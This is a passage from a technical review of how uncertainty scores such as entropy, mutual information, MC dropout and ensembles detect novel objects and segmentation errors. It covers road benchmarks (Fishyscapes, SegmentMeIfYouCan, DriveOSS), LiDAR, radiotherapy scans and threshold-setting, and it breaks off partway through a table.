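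Detecting unfamiliar scans and detecting segmentation errors can require different scores for the same scan. If a scan came from an unfamiliar scanner but the network outlined the organ correctly, a high score improves AUROC for novelty but worsens the risk-coverage curve, because it sends an accurate outline to review.

### Setting the threshold

AUROC and AP depend only on the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves both measures unchanged, but a threshold set beforehand then flags more inputs than intended. FPR95 uses a threshold, but one chosen with the test data's labels.

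DriveOSS has 17 validation sequences and 16 test sequences that contain outliers, recorded in different places. For each method, Yan and colleagues find the threshold that catches 95% of the outlier points in the validation sequences, then apply it unchanged to the test sequences. They label points that score above it as outliers and keep the predicted class for all others.

They then recompute the intersection over union for each known class, counting false alarms as errors. For P3Former with a score called RbA, which is high when a point scores low for every known class, the value fell from 61.6% to 2.1% for cars and from 83.4% to 0.1% for vegetation. The drop for vegetation means that nearly every vegetation point the network had labelled correctly was marked as an outlier. The AUROC of this combination was 89.8%.

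This procedure needs outliers for validation, so the threshold depends on which ones the engineers collect. If the validation set holds mostly large boxes, a threshold that catches 95% of its points may catch far fewer points on a ladder. Engineers can instead use only familiar data and choose a threshold that flags, say, 5% of it, as Liu and colleagues did for the energy score. This fixes the rate of false alarms, but the share of novel objects caught remains unknown.

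### Thresholds in a radiotherapy study

In *Enhancing online adaptive radiotherapy with uncertainty based segmentation error and out-of-distribution detection*, Van Lente, Pluim and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for a clinical task. In online adaptive radiotherapy, staff take a new magnetic resonance (MR) scan at each session and adapt the treatment plan while the patient waits, which leaves little time to correct outlines. The network outlines the prostate, bladder and rectum. The researchers used 216 scans of 36 patients, with 65 scans from 10 patients kept for testing, and drew 50 samples per image with MC dropout.

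To find misclassified pixels, van Lente and colleagues used one class's term of the predictive entropy at a time, $-\bar p \log \bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of that class, such as "bladder". For all three organs, this term was 0.05 or lower for at least 97% of correct predictions and above 0.10 for at least 70% of incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect predictions had values close to 0.35.

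The seven thresholds selected from these distributions ranged from 0.30 to 0.36. Pixels above the threshold were classed as uncertain and the rest as certain. The Dice score was much higher for the certain pixels at every threshold, and the gap widened as the threshold rose.

Part of that widening follows from the formula. The term peaks at 0.368, when $\bar p$ is about 37%, and is 0.347 when $\bar p$ is 50%. A threshold of 0.30 flags probabilities between about 17% and 61%, while 0.36 flags only those between about 29% and 45%. At a threshold of 0.35 or more, a pixel with equal probabilities of bladder and background therefore counts as certain. Every pixel in the uncertain group then has an organ probability below 50%, so the network usually labels it as something else. The group therefore contains few pixels correctly labelled as the organ, and its Dice score must be low.

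The thresholds also miss confident mistakes. Up to 30% of the incorrect predictions may have had values of 0.10 or less, far below any threshold in the range. Van Lente and colleagues suggest highlighting uncertain areas for clinicians, one plausible use for pixel-level flags, but leave it to a future study to measure whether this saves time.

They also tested whether the network could recognise a type of scan it had not been trained on. On MR scans of ten healthy volunteers, taken with a different contrast setting, the Dice score for the prostate dropped from 85.7% to 64.6%. Mean mutual information over the whole scan separated all ten from the patients' scans. This is covariate shift rather than class novelty, because the organs were the same.

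The result shows that some threshold separates these two groups, but one chosen beforehand might not have. Ten scans is also a small sample. A detector that misses one in five such scans on average would still catch all ten about 11% of the time. Van Lente and colleagues acknowledge that the groups differed in anatomy as well as contrast, and that other kinds of unfamiliar scans need testing.

### When conditions change

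A threshold can stop working even if the detector ranks pixels as well as before. Suppose the scores of known pixels follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold flags the top 5%. If fog raises every score by 0.5, the threshold flags 12.6% of known pixels; if fog raises every score by 1, it flags 26%. The scores of novel pixels rise by the same amount, so AUROC stays the same and an engineer can't detect the problem from AUROC alone. Angus and colleagues found higher entropy for the same classes on Indian roads, which suggests that such shifts happen in practice.

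A new camera can also lower the scores, in which case the detector will raise fewer false alarms but miss more novel objects. Operators would readily notice extra alarms, but they might not notice missed objects until one caused an accident.

Precision depends on how common novel objects are, so it can change even if the scores stay the same. The DriveOSS test sequences contain about 308 outlier points per frame, compared with 86 in the validation sequences. LIDO did slightly worse on the test sequences by two measures, with AUROC falling from 93.0% to 91.7% and FPR95 rising from 30.1% to 32.7%. But its AP improved from 3.4% to 4.4%, probably because outliers were more common.

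The obvious remedy is to recalibrate the detector under the new conditions. A sample of familiar scenes is enough to restore the false alarm rate, but checking the catch rate requires labelled novel objects from those conditions, which are hard to obtain.

### From pixel scores to an image score

To decide whether to reject a whole scan, the system has to combine its pixel scores into a single number. Kahl and colleagues compare three ways of doing this: adding up all the scores in the image, taking the highest total in any window 10 pixels wide in each dimension, and averaging only the scores above a threshold.

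When Kahl and colleagues added up the scores on computed tomography (CT) scans of lung nodules, the sum rose with nodule size. Uncertainty tends to concentrate at the border, and doubling the diameter of a round nodule makes its surface four times as large. A large, ordinary nodule can therefore score higher than a small, unfamiliar one. Dividing the sum by the size of the predicted nodule removed the correlation.

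The choice of pooling can reverse a result. Kahl and colleagues trained networks on street scenes from the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* and used Cityscapes photographs as the unfamiliar images, another case of covariate shift. The AUROC for an ensemble's predictive entropy was 0.72 with the sum and 0.33 with the most uncertain window. At 0.33, the detector usually ranks the photographs as more familiar than the game images. This may be because they had randomly swapped some class labels to create ambiguity, so even a familiar image could contain a very uncertain window. Pooling hardly affected the AUROC for the ensemble's mutual information, which was 0.90 with the sum and 0.91 with the window.

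The best pooling method also depends on how much of the image is unfamiliar. A new contrast setting affects the entire scan, which suits the average that van Lente and colleagues used. A crate that covers 0.12% of a street image raises the average by only 0.0012 nats, even if each of its pixels scores 1 nat higher than the asphalt it replaced. The most uncertain window could contain the crate, but it could equally fall on the border between a car and the road. Kahl and colleagues found no method that was best on every dataset and recommend trying several, since pooling takes little extra computation once the pixel scores exist.

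## What the road benchmarks found

Between 2019 and 2021, three research groups tested entropy and disagreement scores on street scenes, and their rankings conflict. Angus and colleagues found that mutual information (MI) did best on one network and was among the worst on another. In Fishyscapes, Blum and colleagues found MI clearly better than entropy. In SegmentMeIfYouCan, Chan and colleagues found that Monte Carlo (MC) dropout did about as well as the maximum softmax probability on one dataset and far worse on another. The networks in these tests are now old, but recent papers still reprint the numbers as baselines.

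### Seven scores on two networks

Angus and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes and compared seven scores. Entropy, the maximum softmax probability and ODIN are computed from the softmax. ODIN divides the network's raw outputs by a temperature before taking the maximum probability. MI and the sum of variances measure disagreement among dropout samples. The Mahalanobis score measures how far a pixel's features lie from those of the known classes, and the confidence score comes from an extra output branch trained to estimate how reliable each prediction is. ODIN had an advantage because its temperature was tuned on some OOD images.

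One test used the cars and auto-rickshaws of the India Driving Dataset. Another used SUN, a large collection of indoor and outdoor photographs, and counted objects outside the Cityscapes classes as novel. With Cityscapes images mixed in, the Indian test had about 7.5 known pixels for every novel one, and the SUN test had about three. Random guessing would therefore give an average precision (AP) of about 12% on the Indian test and 25% on the SUN test, so both are far easier than finding a small crate on a road.

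With DeepLabV3+ on the Indian data, MI had the highest AUROC and AP, followed by ODIN. With PSPNet, MI was among the worst scores, and on SUN both ODIN and Mahalanobis beat it by a wide margin. Bar charts show the detection results, so the rankings are clearer than the exact gaps. All the scores did much worse on pixels than on whole images in the image classification papers, which normally reported results of 0.95 and above.

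One image suggests how a change of network can reverse the ranking. Both networks gave different parts of an auto-rickshaw, the novel object, different classes, and MI was about equally high on it. But PSPNet's samples disagreed more than DeepLabV3+'s about the ordinary cars nearby, so the rickshaw stood out less. PSPNet was also the weaker segmenter, with an mIoU of 65.9% against 72.5% for the dropout versions of the two networks.

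The choice of formula also affected the results. With DeepLabV3+, the sum of variances was the worst score or close to it on every dataset, although it uses dropout samples, as MI does. It gives less weight to small disagreements between confident predictions, and those disagreements may be the evidence of novelty. The evaluation may also have put it at a disadvantage, because Angus and colleagues saved computation by using 400 equally spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, about 0.0025 apart. In the earlier example of two samples that give road 100% and 90%, the sum of variances is 0.005, only two steps above zero, while MI is 0.036. Many differences in the sum of variances could therefore fall between two thresholds and be missed.

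### The auto-rickshaw and the flooded road

Both networks classified a rickshaw as a car, and no entropy threshold could flag it without also flagging the real cars around it. Splitting a rickshaw into several classes is a worse segmentation than labeling it a car, but a score can detect the split.

Entropy was also too low on the flooded road and too high on the shaded side of an ordinary street. Angus and colleagues do not explain the difference and call for research into it. A plausible reason is that entropy measures doubt between the known classes. Shade can make pavement hard to tell from road, whereas floodwater, a flat surface where a road should be, may resemble only one class.

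Angus and colleagues also tried to remove the false alarms along class borders with erosion and dilation, standard image filters that shrink and grow regions, but this improved performance by only about 0.001. Borders may contain too few pixels to affect a pixel-level measure much, even though they look prominent on a score map, and a filter that removes thin lines can also erase parts of small objects. The small gain is notable because MI's main theoretical advantage is that it ignores evenly split borders.

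### Fishyscapes

In 2019, Blum and colleagues compared scores on DeepLab-v3+ networks. They computed entropy and the maximum softmax probability from an ordinary network, and MI from their reproduction of Bayesian DeepLab, Mukhoti and Gal's dropout version. All values are percentages.

| Score | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
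| Random guessing | 2.5 | 95.0 | 0.3 | 95.0 | – |
| Maximum softmax probability | 12.9 | 39.8 | 1.8 | 44.8 | 80.3 |
| Entropy | 15.4 | 39.8 | 2.9 | 44.8 | 80.3 |
| MI, MC dropout | 48.7 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 38.5 | 73.8 |

On both datasets, MI had more than three times the AP of entropy, but the two scores came from different networks. Bayesian DeepLab had a smaller encoder (Xception-65 instead of Xception-71) and different training, and the table does not give its predictive entropy on novel objects. Some of the gain could therefore come from dropout training or from averaging the samples, rather than from disagreement between them.

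The gain also came with lower segmentation accuracy. Mukhoti and Gal's original lost only about one point of mIoU. The reproduction lost 6.5 points, perhaps partly because of its smaller encoder, and Angus and colleagues lost 6.8 when they added dropout to DeepLabV3+. Designers of a planner that relies on the labels would have to weigh better detection of crates against more mistakes on pavements and pedestrians.

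From Static to Lost & Found, AP fell by about 80% for both entropy and MI, but MI deteriorated more on FPR95, which does not depend on how rare novel pixels are. MI's FPR95 rose from 15.5% to 38.5%, while entropy's rose only from 39.8% to 44.8%. Much of entropy's drop in AP therefore probably reflects the smaller share of novel pixels. Blum and colleagues attribute the general gap between these datasets to the small objects and the different scenery. The Lost & Found images come from small residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks, and false alarms were common where the scene looked unlike Cityscapes.

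The objects in Static are pasted in, but results on Fishyscapes Web, the companion set of pasted web images, suggest that MI did not depend on crude pasting to detect them. Blum and colleagues improved the blending of the objects in Web between the March and June 2019 versions. MI's AP rose slightly, from 52.1% to 54.7%, and entropy's stayed at about 24%, while the AP of the best detector based on the density of the network's features fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects also changed between versions, so this was not a controlled test.

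Even so, catching 95% of the novel pixels in Lost & Found with MI means also flagging 38.5% of the known ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged pixels would be novel. A prior network, the design Malinin and Gales proposed for distributional uncertainty, had the highest AP on Lost & Found, at 34.3%. However, it used void pixels as examples of outliers, and its FPR95 was even higher than MI's, at 47.4%.

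### SegmentMeIfYouCan

Two years later, Chan and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability, MC dropout and a deep ensemble on real images only. They scored MC dropout and the ensemble by MI. Each cell in the table below gives AP, then FPR95, in percent.

| Dataset | AP of guessing | Maximum softmax | MC dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 14 | 28.0 / 72.0 | 28.9 / 69.5 | 17.7 / 91.1 |
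| RoadObstacle21 | 0.3 | 15.7 / 16.6 | 3.7 / 50.6 | 1.1 / 77.2 |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found, validation images | 0.3 | 5.6 / 40.5 | 14.4 / 47.8 | 0.3 / 90.4 |
| Lost and Found, without children and bicycles | 0.8 | 30.1 / 33.2 | 36.2 / 36.0 | 2.9 / 82.0 |

MC dropout had a higher AP than maximum softmax on three of the four datasets, though only slightly higher on RoadAnomaly21. Its FPR95 was better only on RoadAnomaly21. On the two Lost and Found sets, its highest scores must have been more reliable than those of maximum softmax, but the hardest objects were at least as hard to find.

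The results look worse when measured by the number of objects found. With the benchmark's default threshold and an overlap limit of 0.5, dropout found 37 of the 262 anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 and raised 1,391 false alarms in 100 images. Maximum softmax found 29 and raised 714. On RoadObstacle21, dropout found 13 of 388 obstacles and maximum softmax found 62. On the same graphics card, dropout took 19.7 seconds per image and maximum softmax took 1.2 seconds, although the two ran on different networks.

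### The ensemble's poor result

The ensemble did worst on every dataset, and on the Fishyscapes images its AP was no better than guessing. This is surprising, because ensemble members can differ more than dropout samples do. According to the appendix, the members share one architecture and start from different random weights, as is standard. Chan and colleagues do not name the architecture or give the number of members, and their table of segmentation accuracies omits the ensemble.

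Without the filter that discards small patches, the ensemble produced about 1.5 million false alarms on RoadAnomaly21, or 15,000 per image, compared with 1,391 in total for dropout. The ensemble's MI map must have been mostly specks. This could happen if the members differed only slightly and almost at random from one pixel to the next, although faulty training could have the same effect.

On RoadAnomaly21, the ensemble's pixel-level F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 27.8% at the threshold that maximized it. Flagging every pixel would give about 25%, so the ensemble's anomaly score contained very little information about where the anomalies were.

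An ensemble's MI worked well when Kahl and colleagues tested it with street photographs and video game images, so these results don't rule out ensembles in general. However, that test involved covariate shift in whole images. Chan and colleagues also give no predictive entropy for their ensemble, so its poor result could be due to the networks or to MI.

### Why the order reverses

Object size does not seem to explain why dropout lost by so much on RoadObstacle21. All the methods tended to do worse on smaller objects, but the obstacles in Lost and Found are in the same size range and cover the same share of the image (0.12%), and dropout had the higher AP there.

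Road surface has a large effect on both scores. Chan and colleagues divide RoadObstacle21 into seven kinds of scene. The AP of maximum softmax ranged from 2.1% on a wet road reflecting the sun to 69.3% on dark asphalt with leaves. Dropout's AP was lower on all seven, ranging from 0.2% to 27.9%, so no single difficult texture explains the reversal.

Covariate shift explains more of it. Lost and Found uses the same camera set-up as Cityscapes, whereas RoadObstacle21 has different cameras and surfaces such as gravel and brick. A dropout network trained only on Cityscapes roads may give conflicting predictions for an unfamiliar road as well as for the obstacle on it. RoadAnomaly21 is harder to explain this way, because its images come from all over the world and dropout still stayed level with maximum softmax there.

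The difference in underlying networks fits the pattern best. Maximum softmax ran on a DeepLabv3+ network with a WideResNet38 encoder and an mIoU of 90.3%, while dropout ran on one with an Xception encoder, listed at 80.3%. The true gap may be larger, because Blum and colleagues give the same figure for their network without dropout. A classifier trained on void pixels and a density estimate of the network's features also ran on the Xception network. These two methods and dropout compute very different scores on the same network, and all three beat maximum softmax on RoadAnomaly21 and fell behind it on RoadObstacle21.

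A clean test would also run maximum softmax on the Xception network, but the published tables contain no such row. It is also unclear why this network would do relatively well on one dataset and badly on the other. The benchmark compares combinations of a score and a network, so the dropout row is weak evidence about disagreement by itself.

Pooling pixels from all images to compute AP may make the losses larger. The ensemble had an AP of at least 5.6% on five of the seven surfaces, and 34.3% on cracked road, where maximum softmax reached 11.7%. Yet its AP for the whole dataset was 1.1%. A pooled ranking compares pixels from different scenes, so if sunlit wet asphalt in one image scores higher than a crate on gravel in another, the asphalt counts against the detector. A car that uses a fixed threshold faces a similar problem when it drives from one surface to another. The share of obstacle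 pixels, which affects AP, may also differ between surfaces.

The results also varied with the kind of object. On the 23 RoadAnomaly21 images that contain only unfamiliar vehicles, such as rickshaws, carriages and jet skis, dropout had an AP of 35.2%, against 30.2% for maximum softmax. On the 59 images with only animals, the two were almost equal, at 24.8% for dropout and 25.2% for maximum softmax. An unfamiliar vehicle resembles several known classes, so the predictions from different dropout samples can differ more. This is consistent with the success of MI on some auto-rickshaws, but 23 images are too few to confirm it.

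### The baselines in 2025

*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, December 2025) still uses these rows for comparison. It repeats the 2021 AP values for maximum softmax and the ensemble but gives slightly different ones for dropout, including 4.9% instead of 3.7% on RoadObstacle21. It also adds a row for entropy, which the 2021 tables lack. Entropy had an AP of 30.0% on RoadAnomaly21, 28.4% on RoadObstacle21 and 47.1% on Lost and Found, higher than maximum softmax on all three. The order was the same on Fishyscapes. On RoadObstacle21, however, entropy had a worse FPR95 than maximum softmax, at 26.7% against 16.6%.

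The new method in the paper is a form of evidential deep learning, which tries to obtain a measure of ignorance without sampling. For each pixel, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each of *C* classes. The uncertainty is

$$U = \frac{C}{C + \text{total evidence}},$$

so it is 1 when there is no evidence for any class. With 19 classes and a total evidence of 171, it drops to 0.1.

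Brosch and colleagues trained the same architecture with eleven different weightings of the loss. On RoadAnomaly21, AP ranged from 33.4% to 54.3%, and every setting beat entropy. On RoadObstacle21, it ranged from 1.6% to 30.7%, and only one setting beat entropy. They chose the final setting by its results on Lost and Found, where it reached 53.6%. It reached 43.6% on RoadAnomaly21 but only 2.8% on RoadObstacle21. Two neighbouring rows of the results table have identical RoadObstacle21 figures, so the 2.8% may be a copying error, but similar settings did little better, at 4.9% and 8.8%.

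Changing the training loss can therefore alter AP on RoadObstacle21 almost twentyfold without any change in architecture. This makes it more plausible that dropout failed there because of the network and its training. However, the new rows and the baselines may not cover the same images. Brosch and colleagues describe RoadObstacle21 as having 412 images, which matches the 327 standard test images plus 85 taken at night or in extreme weather, and the 2021 results exclude those 85.

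Entropy can also do far better when the network is trained differently. In the 2021 tables, the entropy of a network retrained with proxy outliers had an AP of about 85% on both RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21.

### Bad weather

The 85 extra images give some idea of how night and snow affect these scores. Maximum softmax had an AP of 6.0% at night and 1.6% in a snowstorm, well below its 15.7% on the standard images. Dropout reached 4.2% and 0.5%. The ensemble did best of the three at night, with 11.5%, but reached only 0.6% in the snowstorm.

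*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ComsAmy, a larger test for such conditions. It contains 468 images from the internet, 250 in clear weather and 218 in conditions such as rain, fog, snow, sandstorms or darkness. Anomalies of 48 types cover 13% of the pixels, about as much as in RoadAnomaly21. An object counts as an anomaly only if it fits no Cityscapes class, is in the driving area or could move into it, and is large or heavy enough to affect the car in a collision. Twigs and roadside billboards are labelled void.

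Xia and colleagues report that leading detectors lose much of their performance in these conditions. For example, Mask2Anomaly, a recent detector that classifies whole regions instead of single pixels, raises false alarms in rain and poor light. Such detectors are much stronger than plain entropy on the older benchmarks, but that progress has not solved covariate shift. However, the clear and bad-weather images do not come from repeated drives past the same objects, so a difference between the two groups cannot be attributed to weather alone.

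One method combines entropy and energy in a single anomaly score, based on the idea that they are complementary. Together with training on synthetic anomalies, this score improved existing detectors by an average of about 5% in AP and 10% in FPR95.

### Entropy on LiDAR points

DriveOSS, published in October 2026, tests outlier detection on LiDAR points instead of pixels. Yan and colleagues trained the segmentation networks only on scenes without benchmark outliers, adding two other LiDAR datasets to increase variety. The test scenes contain real objects such as ladders, office chairs, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. Anything outside the 19 known classes counts as an outlier if it is on the drivable surface or right beside it, but permanent background fixtures such as benches and bus shelters do not count.

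Yan and colleagues computed entropy and four other scores from the outputs of these networks, some of which also used camera images. They report substantial gaps between accuracy on the known classes, the ranking of anomalies, and performance on the combined task of labelling known points and flagging novel ones. Labelling the known classes well therefore does not guarantee that a network's scores will pick out unknown objects.

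DriveOSS includes night, cloud, rain and snow, but its overall results mostly reflect clear weather. Clear scenes make up 47% of the test frames but contain 77% of the outlier points. They have about 500 outlier points per frame, compared with 108 in rain, so a detector that worked equally well in both conditions would still have a lower AP in rain. Yan and colleagues tested neither MC dropout nor ensembles, so it is unclear whether disagreement would have done better than entropy on these points.

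## Why misclassified known pixels and novel objects receive similar scores

A novelty detector should score a crate on the road higher than correctly labelled asphalt or a patch of pavement that the network has mislabelled as road. Benchmarks count both the asphalt and the pavement as known pixels. Because correctly labelled pixels make up most of any image, the results mainly measure how well a detector separates novel pixels from correctly labelled ones, and say little about how it ranks novel objects against misclassified known pixels.

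### A limit on every score from class probabilities

Suppose novel pixels and misclassified known pixels have the same distribution of softmax outputs, so that an output such as 60% road and 40% pavement is equally common in both groups. Any score computed only from a pixel's softmax output then has the same distribution in both groups, because identical outputs produce identical scores. Every threshold flags the same share of each group, and the AUROC between them is 0.5. This holds for entropy, maximum softmax probability and any other such score, including one that a network learns from examples.

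Real groups are never exactly alike, but the argument extends to near matches. Consider every possible set of rows, and compare the share of novel pixels that fall in the set with the share of misclassified pixels that do. The largest difference over all sets is the total variation distance δ. A threshold selects one such set, so it can catch a share of novel pixels at most δ larger than the share of misclassified pixels it flags. The ROC curve can therefore never rise more than δ above the diagonal, and the area under it satisfies

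$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le \frac{1}{2} + \delta - \frac{\delta^2}{2}.$$

If δ is 0.2, no score from the probabilities can separate the two groups with an AUROC above 0.68.

Sampling gives the detector several rows of probabilities per pixel. The same bound then applies to the collection of rows, so sampling helps only if the disagreement among samples differs between novel and misclassified pixels. In the earlier example with four samples per pixel, the novel object and the known person in a rare pose had the same value on every measure. Max-logit and energy use the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards, so they can separate the two groups better than the bound for probabilities allows. Their limit depends on how much the logits of the two groups overlap.

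Two pixels can have the same entropy but different class probabilities. A pixel split evenly between person and rider has the same entropy as one split evenly between car and road, but a detector that used all the class probabilities could treat them differently. Rounding can also make scores overlap. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1, which gives different images the same score. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, this lowered the AUROC from 95% to 86% for distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones. Computing the softmax in 64-bit arithmetic largely removed the problem.

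### What raises the scores of known pixels

Borders between classes are the most visible cause. Some and Namboodiri compared the mistakes of three quite different networks on Cityscapes and found that they occurred in similar regions, many along the edges of objects. Even a person may struggle to tell which object a boundary pixel belongs to. An edge filter was a poor substitute for entropy, because most edges in a photograph lie inside an object or where the network labels both sides correctly. In the earlier examples, distant objects and shaded streets also raised uncertainty.

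Rare classes are another cause. For each class, Some and Namboodiri computed the AUROC of entropy for separating misclassified pixels from correct ones. For a DRN network, it was 0.97 for sky and cars, but only 0.69 for fences and 0.65 for walls. The classes with high values were common or covered large areas. With fewer training examples, a network may spread its probabilities over several classes even when its top choice is correct, so a correctly labelled fence can have entropy as high as a mislabelled one.

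Covariate shift affects whole images at once. When Some and Namboodiri applied the Cityscapes networks to Dark Zurich, a set of night scenes, DRN's mIoU was only 7% and the AUROC of its entropy fell from 0.93 to 0.61. Their method flagged 77% of DRN's pixels and caught 81% of its mistakes with a precision of 69%, which implies that about 66% of all pixels were wrong. Flagging 77% of the pixels at random would have caught 77% of the mistakes with a precision of 66%, so entropy added very little, although they describe the precision and recall on these images as good. Entropy helped more with OneFormer, where flagging 43% of the pixels caught 60% of the mistakes.

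### What lowers the scores of novel objects

A novel object gets a low score when it resembles one known class, as the crate resembled road and some auto-rickshaws resembled cars. The same happens with LiDAR. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner, 2025) used SemanticKITTI, a set of road laser scans with 19 known classes. The study excluded from training the dataset's outlier class, which includes rubbish bins, placards and animals.

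The predictive entropy of a deep ensemble detected these outliers with an AUROC of 73% and an FPR95 of 76%. In one scene, it missed a placard completely but flagged the border between the pavement and the vegetation. The entropies of known and novel pixels overlapped considerably, especially at middle and high values. Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner attribute the false alarms to aleatoric uncertainty, which predictive entropy includes. They give no results for mutual information (MI), which measures disagreement between ensemble members, because they argue that it is not properly defined for novel inputs. Their test therefore does not show whether MI would have been higher for the placard than for the border.

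Clutter can also hide an unfamiliar region whose scores are fairly high. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) added patches of noise to satellite images. In one example, from a fairly uniform area, the patch stood out clearly on the entropy map. In another, from an area with more complex land cover, it could not be told apart from its surroundings. These are single examples, and noise is not a novel object, but a crate beside a cluttered kerb could be just as hard to pick out if its familiar surroundings also scored high.

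### Thirty-three mistakes for every novel pixel

Some and Namboodiri's results imply that their networks mislabelled about 3% to 5% of Cityscapes pixels. If a network mislabelled 4% of the known pixels in the earlier precision example, where 2,517 pixels (0.12%) are novel, it would misclassify about 83,800 pixels, or 33 for every novel one.

Misclassified pixels far outnumber novel ones. Even if a detector never flagged a correctly labelled pixel, only 2.9% of its alarms would be novel pixels if it caught equal shares of the novel and misclassified ones. For half of its alarms to be novel while it still caught 95% of the novel pixels, it could flag no more than about 2,400 of the 83,800 misclassified pixels.

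The ratio of misclassified known pixels to novel pixels depends on the test images. At the same error rate, it would be 13 to 1 if novel objects made up 0.3% of the pixels, as in Fishyscapes Lost & Found. In RoadAnomaly21, where they make up 14%, novel pixels would outnumber misclassified known pixels four to one. A detector that confuses the two can therefore still have a respectable average precision (AP) on RoadAnomaly21.

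### How AUROC hides the confusion

If a share *e* of the known pixels is misclassified, the overall AUROC is a weighted average:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = (1-e)\,A_{\text{correct}} + e\,A_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $A_{\text{correct}}$ is the AUROC against correctly labelled pixels and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ the AUROC against misclassified ones.

A hypothetical detector has an AUROC of 0.97 for separating novel pixels from correctly classified known pixels, but only 0.55 for separating them from misclassified ones, which is barely better than guessing. If 4% of known pixels are misclassified, its overall AUROC is 0.96 × 0.97 + 0.04 × 0.55, or 0.953. Ranking every novel pixel above every misclassified one would raise the overall AUROC only to 0.971. Improving the AUROC against correctly classified pixels from 0.97 to 0.989 would have the same effect, so you can't tell from the overall AUROC which of the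 two improved.

FPR95 has the same weakness. The detector in the earlier example, with an FPR95 of 5%, flagged about 104,700 known pixels. These could include all 83,800 misclassified pixels and only 1% of the correctly labelled ones. In that case, 80% of the pixels counted as false alarms would be ones the network had misclassified.

### The misclassification test in Fishyscapes

In an appendix to their benchmark, Blum and colleagues tested whether their scores could find misclassified pixels. They used images from two foggy-street datasets, all of WildDash, which has driving scenes from around the world, and 50 random images from the street dataset Mapillary Vistas, ignoring void pixels. The conditions were much harder than in Cityscapes. Random guessing had an AP of 38.9%, which means that about 39% of the pixels were misclassified. If novel objects again covered 0.12% of the image, misclassified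 pixels would outnumber novel ones by more than 300 to 1.

The table shows some of the results, in percent. Max J is presumably Youden's index, the largest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate at any threshold.

| Score | AP | Max J | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 38.9 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.4 | 43.6 | 45.5 |
| Entropy, one prediction | 68.4 | 43.5 | 45.5 |
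| MI, MC dropout | 70.4 | 40.7 | 30.3 |
| Predictive entropy, MC dropout | 73.8 | 41.6 | 30.3 |
| Prior network | 65.0 | 29.7 | 37.5 |

Dropout scores higher than the ordinary network on AP and slightly lower on max J. The dropout network segmented these images much less accurately, so it probably had more misclassified pixels to find, which tends to raise AP but not max J. Blum and colleagues conclude that no method was significantly better than the others.

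Within the dropout network, predictive entropy detected mistakes slightly better than MI by both measures. The prior network's rank changed most between the two tasks. It had the highest AP for novel objects on Lost & Found, but the lowest max J of all eight scores for detecting mistakes. A score can therefore be good at detecting novel objects without being equally good at detecting mistakes, although the two tests also used different images.

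Blum and colleagues left out the classifier with an extra "void" class because labeling a known pixel "void" misclassifies it, so the detector would create the errors it was meant to find.

### Scores that do well on one task only

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores designed to detect novelty alongside scores designed to detect errors, but on whole-image classification rather than segmentation. Their main measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), with the error rate as the risk, so lower is better.

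The table compares the maximum softmax probability with the distance-based Mahalanobis score. It gives AURC in thousandths for a vision transformer on CIFAR-100.

| Test images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 14.2 | 21.4 |
| Corrupted versions of familiar images | 69.0 | 83.4 |
| Unseen kinds within a known category | 70.0 | 158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 238 | 219 |
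| New classes from TinyImageNet | 255 | 222 |
| House numbers | 456 | 470 |

The Mahalanobis score did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. It did especially poorly on unseen kinds of a familiar category. For that test, the network learned broad categories with one kind held out of each. Images of the held-out kinds still had a correct label, and the network often chose it, so a large distance from the training images was a poor sign of a mistake.

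Across all their data, Jaeger and colleagues found that novelty-detection methods generally performed best only when the new classes were very different from the training classes. House numbers are an exception in this table. No method consistently beat the softmax baselines across all conditions.

Another experiment compared MI with expected entropy, using 50 dropout samples per image. If MI measured epistemic uncertainty and expected entropy measured aleatoric uncertainty, MI should have done better on new classes and expected entropy on familiar images. Expected entropy was generally better on familiar images, but MI had no consistent advantage on new classes. For a convolutional network tested on held-out classes from iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, the AURC (lower is better) was 218 with MI and 175 with expected entropy. When the network had trained on CIFAR-100 and the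 new images came from TinyImageNet, MI was slightly better, at 302 against 308.

Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified images of known classes from their tests with new classes, so that the results would reflect the new classes. The results therefore do not show whether a score ranks images of new classes above misclassified images of known ones.

### Whether the two uncertainties separate in real images

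MI could rank novel objects above borders if it really isolated epistemic uncertainty. Kahl and colleagues tested this in segmentation by controlling both the ambiguity of the images and the shift between training and test data. They used three kinds of images:

- Artificial 3D scans of spheres and cubes. They blurred the borders of the spheres and simulated three raters who drew the outlines differently. For the shift, they changed features such as the colour, shape or position of the objects.
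- CT scans of lung nodules, each annotated by four raters. The networks trained on benign nodules and met malignant ones in the test, or trained on nodules with one kind of texture and met another.
- The video-game street scenes described earlier, with photographs as the shifted data. The random label changes that made them ambiguous affected five classes, including road and person, with a probability of one third.

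They checked whether a score captured ambiguity by correlating its map with a map of the raters' disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they measured how well the score separated shifted images from familiar ones. For dropout and ensembles, they used expected entropy as the aleatoric score and mutual information as the epistemic score.

| Finding | Artificial shapes | Lung nodules | Street scenes |
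|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric score captures ambiguity | Yes | Partially | Partially |
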